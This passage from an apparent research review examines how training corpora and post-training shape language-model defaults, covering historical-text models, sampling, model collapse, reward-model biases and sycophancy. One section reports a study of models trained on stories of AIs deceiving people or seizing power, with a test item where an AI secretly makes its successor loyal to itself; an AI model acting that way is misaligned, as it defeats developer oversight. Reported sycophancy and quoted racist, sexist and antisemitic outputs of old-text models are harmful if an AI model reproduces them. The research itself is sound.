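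Because people write the corpus, its frequencies already contain some of the mixture of what people do and what they think people should do. A guideline that recommends eight hours of sleep adds to the count of "eight hours" just as a diary entry that records eight hours of sleep does.

*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2024) tested whether model outputs also combine the two senses of "normal", the statistically likely and the ideal. In three settings, the values that models produced shifted away from what was likely and towards an ideal. This happened even with new concepts that the models learned only from the prompt, so they can't simply have been repeating the corpus's frequencies for those concepts. The models' shifts did not always match people's. The cause is less clear, because advice in the corpus could produce such a shift, and so could post-training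 that rewards answers people approve of.

### Models trained only on old text

If a model learns what is probable from its corpus, a model with a standard design but a corpus from another century should treat different things as probable. Several groups have now built such models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and the same basic architecture as Meta's Llama 3. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, 97.7% of them from books in Harvard's libraries.

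Talkie-1930 is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its developers also trained a "modern twin" on the web corpus FineWeb, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares the two. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, the twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation, so the models differ mainly in their training text. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors in the old text explain part of the remaining gap, so the two corpora differ in more than subject matter.

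To find out what these models expect, researchers measure how surprised they are by descriptions of dated events. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and calculated

bits per byte = −Σ ln P(token) / (ln 2 × length in bytes),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the description and the year. Dividing by ln 2 converts the total to bits. Dividing by the length in bytes allows comparisons between models that split text into different tokens.

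TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.604 on descriptions of later ones. Over 100 bytes, that is a difference of about 37 bits, so the model gives the later description a probability about 130 billion times smaller than an earlier one of the same length. For Talkie, the average rose from 1.138 to 1.605. The average for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat across the decades, so descriptions of later events are not harder to predict in general. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. The probabilities Talkie assigned fell for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

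A controlled experiment in Chinese shows that a model's surprise at a text depends on which records its training corpus contains, not just on the corpus's cutoff year. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. Liu then measured the model's surprise at annals compiled in the twentieth century and divided it by a modern model's surprise at the same passages. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, compared with about 1.00 times when modern models were compared with each other. Liu also trained smaller models that differed only in their corpora. Adding later court records lowered the before-and-after figure from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' results began to diverge in the 1820s, when the added records start.

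### How later text leaked in

Some text from after the cutoffs got into the corpora. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws, and the released model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, and that an earlier version described the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to publications that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The library's records gave only the year each series started, so later volumes passed the date filter.

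To look for such leaks, Luo and colleagues tested the models on 1,744 of the events. The version of TypewriterLM with the most instruction training gave correct information beyond what the question contained for 20.3% of events before the cutoff and 0.6% of those after it. The second figure probably understates how much later text leaked in, because the model also failed to give such information for most events before the cutoff. Luo and colleagues add that modern social values, which are harder to detect than dates, could also have leaked in.

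Post-training can also bring in modern habits. Levine and colleagues built Talkie's first instruction data from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a current Claude model to judge its answers. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by allowing only responses made of words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words.

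### What the old models answer

Talkie's documented answers on social questions reflect attitudes that were common in print at the time. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) describes a user asking Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Talkie refuses and recommends keeping Black and white people separate. In another answer, it describes women as intellectually inferior to men. The corpus is the obvious source of these views, since nothing in the training objective favours them and the modern influence in Talkie's post-training is unlikely to have supplied them. However, Polay and colleagues give single answers and don't report how often Talkie produces them or what its modern twin would answer.

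A second case comes from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. After the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters continued with a hostile stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model imitated a demographic study and invented contradictory figures. The phrase itself made such text likely. After a neutral opening for a news report from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice that did not mention ethnicity. A prejudice can therefore strongly shape what a model treats as probable in one context and have no visible effect in another.

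A model's defaults also show in its answers to neutral questions. Benjamin Breen, a historian who had tested Talkie before its release, asked it 100 times what year it was. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he reports a median answer of around 1860, some 70 years before the cutoff. He also asked 70 times for its profession, age and home. It overwhelmingly described itself as a man, often living in London, and gave professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Breen thinks the manuals used in post-training, one of them from 1859, made the chat version more Victorian. The corpus also matters, since these are the kinds of people who published English text at the time.

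In a related criticism, Polay and colleagues argue that print from before 1930 overrepresents white, male and elite writers, and that digitisation narrows the record further. Much writing was never printed, and most digitised handwriting has no transcription. A model trained on this record presents the views of a small part of the population as those of the period. The selection of historical text resembles web filtering, which removes some groups' writing more than others'.

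The same thing happens with the meanings of words. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define words whose use had changed during industrialisation. It described a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses, but a train as a line of cars behind a locomotive. Modern models can wrongly apply today's meanings to the past. *HALTT* (2026), a project that traces hateful vocabulary through time, rejected a fully automatic method partly because such models tend to assume that words that are offensive today always were.

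### When modern phrasing looks more likely than the right answer

A model can also treat a style as normal. Luo and colleagues selected questions on timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, from HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenes. They then had a language model rewrite 2,048 of them in the prose of the 1800s. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to different endings, so the model being tested doesn't have to write anything.

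| Model | Timeless subjects, modern wording | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 32.3% | 36.0% |

The modern models did worse in the old style. Two of the three historical models did better, while Talkie's small gain may be chance. So part of what looks like common sense on this test is familiarity with how people write today.

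*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with authentic text, using a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a description of whose answer is wanted. One asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922. The right answer is Basu's own, which credits Indians with introducing Western education. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government, which credits Macaulay.

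For open models, Underwood and colleagues compared the probability of the authentic answer with the probabilities of three to seven wrong ones. With a single right answer, random guessing would succeed between 12.5% and 25% of the time. The table shows how often the authentic answer was the most probable.

| Model | Fill in missing text | Write for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
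| Talkie-1930, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's modern twin, base | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on old text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

The two larger differences between Talkie and its twin are in the first two columns, where the answers are long enough for style to dominate. Both original Qwen models did worse than chance in these columns. Many of the wrong answers were modern imitations, and such models can assign modern phrasing a higher probability than authentic text. If an authentic answer of 200 bytes takes 0.1 bits per byte more to encode than a modern imitation, the total difference is 20 bits, which makes the imitation about a million times more probable under the model. Further training on old text raised the smaller Qwen model's score on missing text from 8.6% to 36.2%.

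The ranking reversed when Underwood and colleagues let models write their own answers and had another model judge them. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 on filling in missing text and 71.4 on writing for a given context, while the chat version of Talkie scored 6.3 and 32.9. A default therefore doesn't limit what a capable model can write once the prompt specifies the context. GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points when it received descriptions that belonged to other questions, so it had been using the correct ones.

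Even so, what the best models wrote for a given context scored well below authentic answers, which average 90 on that scale. Underwood and colleagues observe that the models exaggerate the differences between past and present, adding "thee" and "thou" where a novel of the time would not have them and making female characters too pious. This error differs from the low scores by likelihood, but both follow from treating modern prose as the standard.

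### How a majority becomes a default

Most prompts leave most details open. A request for a story about a doctor doesn't give the doctor's name or sex, the town or what anyone has for dinner. For each open detail, the model has a distribution over possible values, and the sampling settings affect how often each value appears in its output. The main setting is the temperature T, which changes a probability pᵢ to

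pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose 70% of comparable texts in the corpus have one value and 30% have another, and the model has learned these shares exactly. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each share and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the majority's share rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

| Setting | Majority value | Minority value |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
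| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Always the top choice | 100% | 0% |

Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. If p is 0.9, a 95 to 5 split between two tokens becomes 100 to 0. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) suggests avoiding this distortion by setting p to 1, so that each token appears as often as the model's probabilities imply. These calculations are exact only if a single token decides the detail. Temperature acts on every token, so its effect on a longer phrase can differ.

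Sampling at a temperature below 1 adds to the effects of curation. In the earlier example of groups A and B, group B wrote 20% of the available text but 7.7% of what remained after filtering. If the model reproduces that share for a detail on which the groups differ, B's version appears in 7.7% of outputs at a temperature of 1 and in 0.7% at a temperature of 0.5.

Defaults also accumulate within one text. If a story has five independent details, each with a 70/30 split, all five take the more common value in 17% of stories at a temperature of 1. That share rises to 43% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 100% if the model always picks the most probable option. The output can then look far more uniform than any single statistic about the corpus would suggest.

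### Cultural defaults and sameness across models

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous et al., 2024) tested the cultural defaults of language models using Arabic prompts with an Arab setting and a gap to fill. It compared the probabilities the models gave to Arab and Western names, foods and drinks in that gap. The models, including those trained only on Arabic, tended to favour the Western choices. A prompt in another language may not be enough to change the default, partly because Arabic text also discusses Western people and products at length.

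A model's defaults can then influence what people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from a model. With suggestions, the Indian participants' writing shifted towards American styles and lost some of its cultural detail. Such text can be collected from the web and used to train later models.

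Different models also produce similar output. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They found that a single model often repeated itself across samples, and that models from different developers gave strikingly similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Switching to another company's model may therefore bring little variety. A likely reason, according to Levine and colleagues, is that modern models all learn from the web, directly or through text that other models generated.

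The corpus can't be the whole explanation, because a base model sampled at a temperature of 1 should vary roughly as much as its text does. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the loss to the people whose preferences guide post-training. Among answers of similar quality, raters tend to prefer the more familiar wording. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and model a rating as the answer's real quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. If training maximises such ratings, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, then equally good answers end up with probabilities proportional to

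P(answer)^(1 + α/β).

This has the same form as the temperature formula, so raters' mild preference for the familiar can make a common answer dominant. If α equals β, for example, the exponent is 2, and a 70/30 split becomes 84/16 with sampling settings unchanged.

Models can still produce some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models to write several answers and state a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with ordinary prompting. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also compares describing with sampling, and links the failure to sample to post-training on instructions. This matters to researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents. The paper cites earlier work in which simulated populations varied less than real ones and differences between groups shrank. A model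 could report that 30% of a population holds a view, yet almost never express that view when asked to answer as a member of the population.

### How rare cases disappear when models train on model output

If developers train a new model on the output of an old one, rare cases can drop out by chance. Suppose a custom appears in one text in 1,000 and the old model reproduces this share exactly. A sample of 1,000 generated texts still has a 37% chance of containing no mention of the custom. A new model trained only on such a sample has no examples to learn from, and its own output can't restore the custom to the data.

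Sharpened sampling speeds this up and also affects cases that are not rare. If each model matches its training text perfectly but generates the next model's training text at a temperature of 0.5, a 70/30 split becomes 84/16 after one generation, 97/3 after two and 99.9/0.1 after three.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained its successor on the output, and repeated the process. The models first lost the rare parts of the distribution, and their later output bore little resemblance to the original text. This decline was much slower when a tenth of the original data was kept in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the damage stayed limited when generated text was added to the original data instead of replacing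 it.

Current practice is closer to the second case, because developers still train on a great deal of human writing. Rewritten pages like those in Nemotron-CC start from a page written by a person, so they keep more of its content than freely generated text would. But mixing in generated text reduces the share of anything that models rarely write. A dialect that appears in 0.01% of human text and in none of the generated text would make up 0.005% of an even mixture of the two.

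### Whether defaults are a problem

Defaulting to what is common can be defended, because a model has to fill gaps somehow and the likeliest value is usually the most useful. If 70 of 100 users want one answer and 30 want another, always giving the majority answer satisfies the most users. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe does not want to answer questions about regional traditions first. Translators and doctors also often have good reason to consider the common meaning or illness first.

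This is a good defence of a default in a single answer, but a weaker one for a system that answers millions of people. Always choosing the majority value fails the same 30 users. It also fails most users once several details are involved. If each of five independent details fits 70% of users, all five fit only 17%. Human writers also fall back on defaults, but these vary much more between writers than between current models.

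The reply also assumes that the majority in the corpus is the majority among the users. Breen's questions to Talkie show how much the two can differ, since most English speakers before 1931 were not professional men in London. A developer could instead choose a default that fits the system's users, or have the model ask about a detail when it matters and omit it otherwise. Users can also state the details themselves, and the *Chronologic* results suggest that capable models will follow them. However, the people whom the default doesn't fit would then have to notice the mismatch and do the extra work of correcting it.

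Leaving a default alone isn't a neutral choice either. According to Polay and colleagues, Talkie's developers thought the usual safety training would bias the model. Polay and colleagues reply that the developers had already biased it by choosing the documents. They want the developers to publish the training data and to work with archivists and historians when designing such models.

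## Does later training remove what the corpus taught?

Most people use an assistant that has gone through post-training, not a base model, so a developer could argue that the corpus matters little as long as later training can correct it. The opposing view is that post-training mostly selects among tendencies the model learned from the corpus. If so, the corpus limits what post-training can produce and still shapes whatever post-training doesn't change.

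Post-training changes a great deal. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training made models' behaviour less like people's across model families and types of post-training, and that the gap between base model and assistant was wider in newer models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training raised the score of SmolLM3, a small open model, on a mathematics test from 58.4% to 82.8%. The model's post-training data included the test's training set, which could explain part of the gain.

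Anthropic's *persona selection model* supports the view that the corpus still matters after later training. It holds that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many human-like characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, by promoting helpful responses and suppressing harmful ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives this some support. It identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil", and found that directions taken from early in pretraining still changed the behaviour of the finished Olmo 3 assistant when amplified. This shows that the traits remain available, but not how often they affect ordinary answers.

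Post-training changes more than a model's surface behaviour. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped internal states between training checkpoints and found that a model's representation of a text stayed largely intact. But post-training had altered weights in the early layers and changed how the model used that text when processing a question, and its judgements got worse.

### What a reward changes and what it leaves alone

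A standard formula shows how both views can be partly right. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use it to describe training against a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case,

P_after(answer) = P_before(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

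Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%. If both receive the same reward, the split stays at 90 to 10 however long training lasts. If the rarer answer receives 2β more reward, the probability of the common one falls to 55%, and if it receives 5β more, to 6%. Post-training can therefore overturn a strong tendency when the alternative is rewarded enough, but can preserve the same tendency when raters have no preference. Real training doesn't match this ideal exactly, because a change on one subject can spread to others.

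### Reward models start from a corpus too

The rewards usually come from a reward model, a language model that developers retrain to score answers by how much people would like them. Because the reward model starts from a pretrained model, that model's tendencies can carry over into the rewards.

Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had given its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The new study used 54 prompts and word lists from psychology. Llama-based models scored words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models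 did, and words about relationships lower. For prompts about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any instruction training. They also trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma assistants, using identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Training on about 100,000 pairs or more largely removed the gap. In an extra test, 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between Qwen, a third model family, and either Llama or Gemma.

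A large gap also remained in two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. But their training method was designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the model's preferences too. This result therefore doesn't show that the gap would remain after ordinary preference training on that much data.

The study also can't show which text caused the difference. Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as data, and nobody outside the two companies can retrain them on each other's corpora. It does show that a developer who uses a reward model to correct an assistant's inherited preferences may be doing so with preferences the reward model itself inherited.

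### Training a model on stories about AI

A controlled test of whether the corpus's effects survive post-training has to vary the corpus and keep post-training the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with text about AI systems. It tested whether a model trained on text about AIs deceiving people or seizing power becomes more likely to choose such actions itself, which the paper calls misaligned behaviour.

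The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a shorter stage with better or more specialised data. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, along with negative mentions of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. The blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced with repeats of other pages. They trained two other models on the ordinary corpus with about 1% of invented documents added. AIs behaved badly in the documents given to one model and well in those given to the other.

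The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, and Tice and colleagues held back the rest to see whether any effect carried over to them. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

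| Text about AI in the corpus | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on questions with matching documents, while the model trained with the aligned documents chose it 9% of the time. The gap was 25 points, down from 36 in the base models, although the two comparisons used different prompts.

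After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that the bad behaviour may have been easier for post-training to target because the model had learned it clearly. They base this on earlier research, and also cite work in which toxic text in the pretraining data ultimately led to safer models. So the effect of a difference in the corpus can persist, shrink or reverse after post-training, and testing only the base model doesn't show which will happen.

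Testing a model before post-training may miss the effect of its pretraining data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model whose pretraining included documents about a desired character from the start scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values before post-training, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could be chance. Most of the difference appeared only after the models were post-trained to act as that character.

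The training documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment closely resembled the test questions. For each question with matching documents, language models had written an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action. The fall from 40% to 6% on the remaining questions shows that the model learned more than a list of answers, but these questions had the same format and came from the same language model. The post-training was also less likely to remove the effect than it could have been, because its safety examples concerned toxic or dangerous requests rather than AIs that seek power.

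Removing text about AI could also cause problems. A model trained without any text on how an AI might cheat in training may not recognise cheating when later training happens to reward it, and would give poor advice on the risks of AI. A more basic concern is that a capable AI might seek power even without training on text that describes AIs doing so, because power helps with almost any goal. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs could then remove the early warning signs without removing the danger. Tests in which a small model chooses between two written options cannot show whether this would happen.

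### When a trained value fades

Another experiment, on a different value, found much less persistence. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 invented reports in which institutions and AI systems take animal welfare into account. They trained a second copy on about as many questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then received ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. A language model graded their answers to 26 questions on topics such as farming and wildlife.

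| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on reports | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on reports lost most of its advantage over the model trained on answers after 2,500 unrelated examples, and essentially all of it after 5,000. Both models still showed some concern for animals, scoring above 50% at the end. The amounts of training text were also unequal, with 5.12 million relevant tokens in the reports and only 0.19 million in the answers. In a separate test, a model trained on animal-welfare reports showed more compassion towards humans than one trained on reports about urban density, and that difference survived instruction training.

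Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started with base models. Tice and colleagues also used far more invented text, about 5.5 billion tokens in their full treatment, or roughly a thousand times as many. Timing alone seems a weaker explanation. When Tice and colleagues added documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout.

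For specialised knowledge, early exposure has a clearer advantage. Companies often save their own data for fine-tuning because they assume this is the cheapest way to adapt a model. But in experiments with chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs, fine-tuned models with 1 billion parameters had 0.8 to 2.0% lower loss on new text from the field if the same specialised text had also made up a small part of pretraining. They also kept more of their general knowledge. For mathematical proofs, such a model even outperformed one with 3 billion parameters that had been trained on the material only in fine-tuning. This is probably because mixing the specialised pages with web text kept the model from memorising them, whereas fine-tuning on those pages alone led to memorisation after a few passes.

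Missing knowledge may be harder to correct than an unwanted tendency. Tice and colleagues cite work in which strict filtering of training data left models "deeply ignorant" of technical topics, and Christian and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that such filtering reduces the risk from adversarial attacks.

### What post-training writes for itself

The strongest evidence for the influence of post-training comes from following models through every stage of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, from 30 open model lineages for sycophancy, meaning giving up an answer because the user disagrees, without new evidence.

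Each trial began with a short account of a moral situation. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend has a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, "wrong" in some trials and "acceptable" in others. The user then stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. Huang and Cai measured how much the opposing opinion raised the probability that the model switched its verdict, compared with the neutral remark.

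In most lineages, models already yielded before post-training, but the behaviour appeared at different points:

- In Olmo 3 7B, the effect rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after midtraining introduced text that resembles instructions.
- K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first measured checkpoint.
- Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. The effect then rose from 0.10 to 0.27.

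The typical change from base model to finished assistant was 0.11, sometimes up and sometimes down. Preference training mostly adjusted an existing tendency toward sycophancy here, though developers often blame it for creating that tendency.

Huang and Cai measured how well each checkpoint predicts which questions the finished model yields on under pressure, beyond what the model's behaviour without pressure already predicts. A score of zero means that the checkpoint adds nothing, and one means a perfect prediction. The median for base models was 0.03. In the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning scored 0.39 to 0.89. Checkpoints after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer chosen answers to rejected ones, generally scored 0.78 to 0.97.

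Two assistants built on the same base model can therefore fail on different cases. On the peanut story, the user's opinion raised the chance of a switch from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant, which has the same base. Huang and Cai found an exception in five versions of Olmo 3 that were trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts. For these, the base model's score ranged from 0.33 to 0.94, so whether the pattern survives depends on the training method as well as on how late the training comes.

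The checkpoint after DPO also reflects every earlier training stage, so its high scores don't mean that DPO produced the whole pattern. In most of these models, little changed after DPO. The test covers 240 English moral accounts with two possible verdicts, and a set of factual claims. Data and methods changed together in these lineages, so the study shows when a pattern forms but not which change causes it.

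### Removing a preference that a model already has

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then post-trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures ranging from none to all of one group's answers. On the topics covered in that training, every model favored the more common group's answers more strongly than its training mixture did when it answered directly. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers came closer to the mixture's proportions.

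To test whether further training can undo a preference, researchers used supervised fine-tuning to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to equal agreement with the two parties. DPO on a balanced mixture left the copies close to their previous leanings, and undoing a strong preference with DPO required a clear majority of opposing answers. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture restored the balance.

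Liu and colleagues suggest a reason that also explains why reinforcement learning can preserve a base model's habits. Their method samples several answers to a question and trains the model on the differences in reward between them. If the model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that none of eight samples will contain it, and the model can't be rewarded for an answer it hasn't produced. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the developer supplies the answer.

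These preferences came from earlier post-training, not from pretraining on trillions of tokens, so the experiment compares methods of correcting them but can't show how firmly pretraining fixes a view. It does show that different post-training methods can have different effects.

Post-training can also remove abilities that the base model had. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of six cultural differences, such as individualism against collectivism. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning made the models choose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even if they had leaned the other way. This effect, which the researchers call default collapse, extended to subjects that training had not covered and to answers in the models' own words.

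With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. In most of these failures they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, so they were not just refusing. The decline was greater when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. This qualifies the earlier defence of defaults, which was that users can always ask for something else.

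However, the ability returned quickly when Dierking and colleagues trained the final Llama models to identify which answer expresses which view. After a small number of updates, both recognition and the ability to follow instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests that the models still had much of the knowledge, although some of the gain may be transfer between the two tasks, which use similar wording. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims, so the study shows what one-sided training can do but not how much it has affected any commercial product.

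### Which disagreements are real

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| Study | Models | Later training | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Llama 3B and Gemma 2B, for the controlled runs | 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs | Scores for single words |
| Tice and colleagues | Four 6.9B models with different corpora | 2.15 million conversations, 270,000 preference pairs | Choices between two actions |
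| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 5,000 ordinary examples | Written answers to 26 questions |
| Huang and Cai | 30 lineages, up to 70B | Whatever the developers used | Changes of verdict under pressure |
| Liu and colleagues | Three models of 7B to 8B | Survey answers in controlled mixtures | Agreement with group majorities |
| Dierking and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 | Answers from one side only | Defaults, and the ability to take the other side |

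Christian and colleagues' results appear to conflict with Huang and Cai's because the two studies measured different things. Christian and colleagues measured a preference for one kind of word, averaged over many words and prompts. Huang and Cai also found that the average amount of yielding was mostly set before post-training, but that post-training determined how yielding varied from question to question. A developer could therefore inherit a general tendency from the corpus and unintentionally determine where it appears.

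Much of the remaining contrast comes from what the later training targeted. Dierking and colleagues trained directly against one side of a value, and the formula for rewards predicts that such pressure will overcome what the corpus taught. Tice and colleagues' post-training hardly addressed the behaviour they tested, so more of the original difference remained. This may also be why the Llama 2 models that Waight and colleagues trained on state-scripted news still gave answers favouring the Chinese government after ordinary instruction training in English.

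The results of Tice and colleagues conflict with those of Brazilek and Tidmarsh. In both experiments the later training was mostly unrelated to the value in question, yet the effect largely persisted in one and faded in the other. The starting model, the dose and the value all differed, and separating their effects would take runs that change one at a time. Other studies also disagree. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one in which the effects of such documents survived reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear when post-training taught the model to reason.

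None of the controlled experiments on corpora used post-training close to that of a current commercial model. Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is now common at the largest developers. A discussion of *the persona selection model* lists the effect of scaling up reinforcement learning as an open question, and one commenter points to a scenario in which reinforcement learning eventually uses more computation than pretraining. Liu and colleagues' explanation implies that even a great deal of reinforcement learning could leave a rare answer rare if the model never tries it, while rewards that favour entirely new behaviour could move a model far from its corpus.

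## Can anyone outside the developer see these choices?

Developers usually describe a model by its benchmark scores, which can stay almost the same when the training text changes. A 2026 study compared two language models with 973 million parameters, the first trained on ordinary filtered web text and the second on data with inserted correlations. The first model's card, *nanochat-d26 ClimbMix base model (973M)*, published by jkminder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives both models' average scores on 22 tasks. The first scored 0.2485 and the second 0.2471, on a scale where guessing earns 0. Scores from repeated training runs differ by about 0.0165, nearly twelve times that gap.

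An average over many tasks hides changes that affect only a few. If a data choice affected just one of the 22 tasks, it would have to shift that task's score by 0.36 to move the average by 0.0165. The treated model also predicted held-out web text slightly worse, at 0.7253 bits per byte against 0.7232, but someone who had only the treated model would have no other score to compare with.

The card does not describe the correlations or what the treated model learned from them. The averages alone don't show whether that model learned a great deal from the inserted text or nothing. A second card, *pretraining priors d26 rl*, gives scores after instruction training and reinforcement learning. The untreated model solved 16.83% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the treated model solved 13.65%. Since jkminder ran the reinforcement learning only once per model, that difference could be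 chance too.

### Searching and counting text in an open corpus

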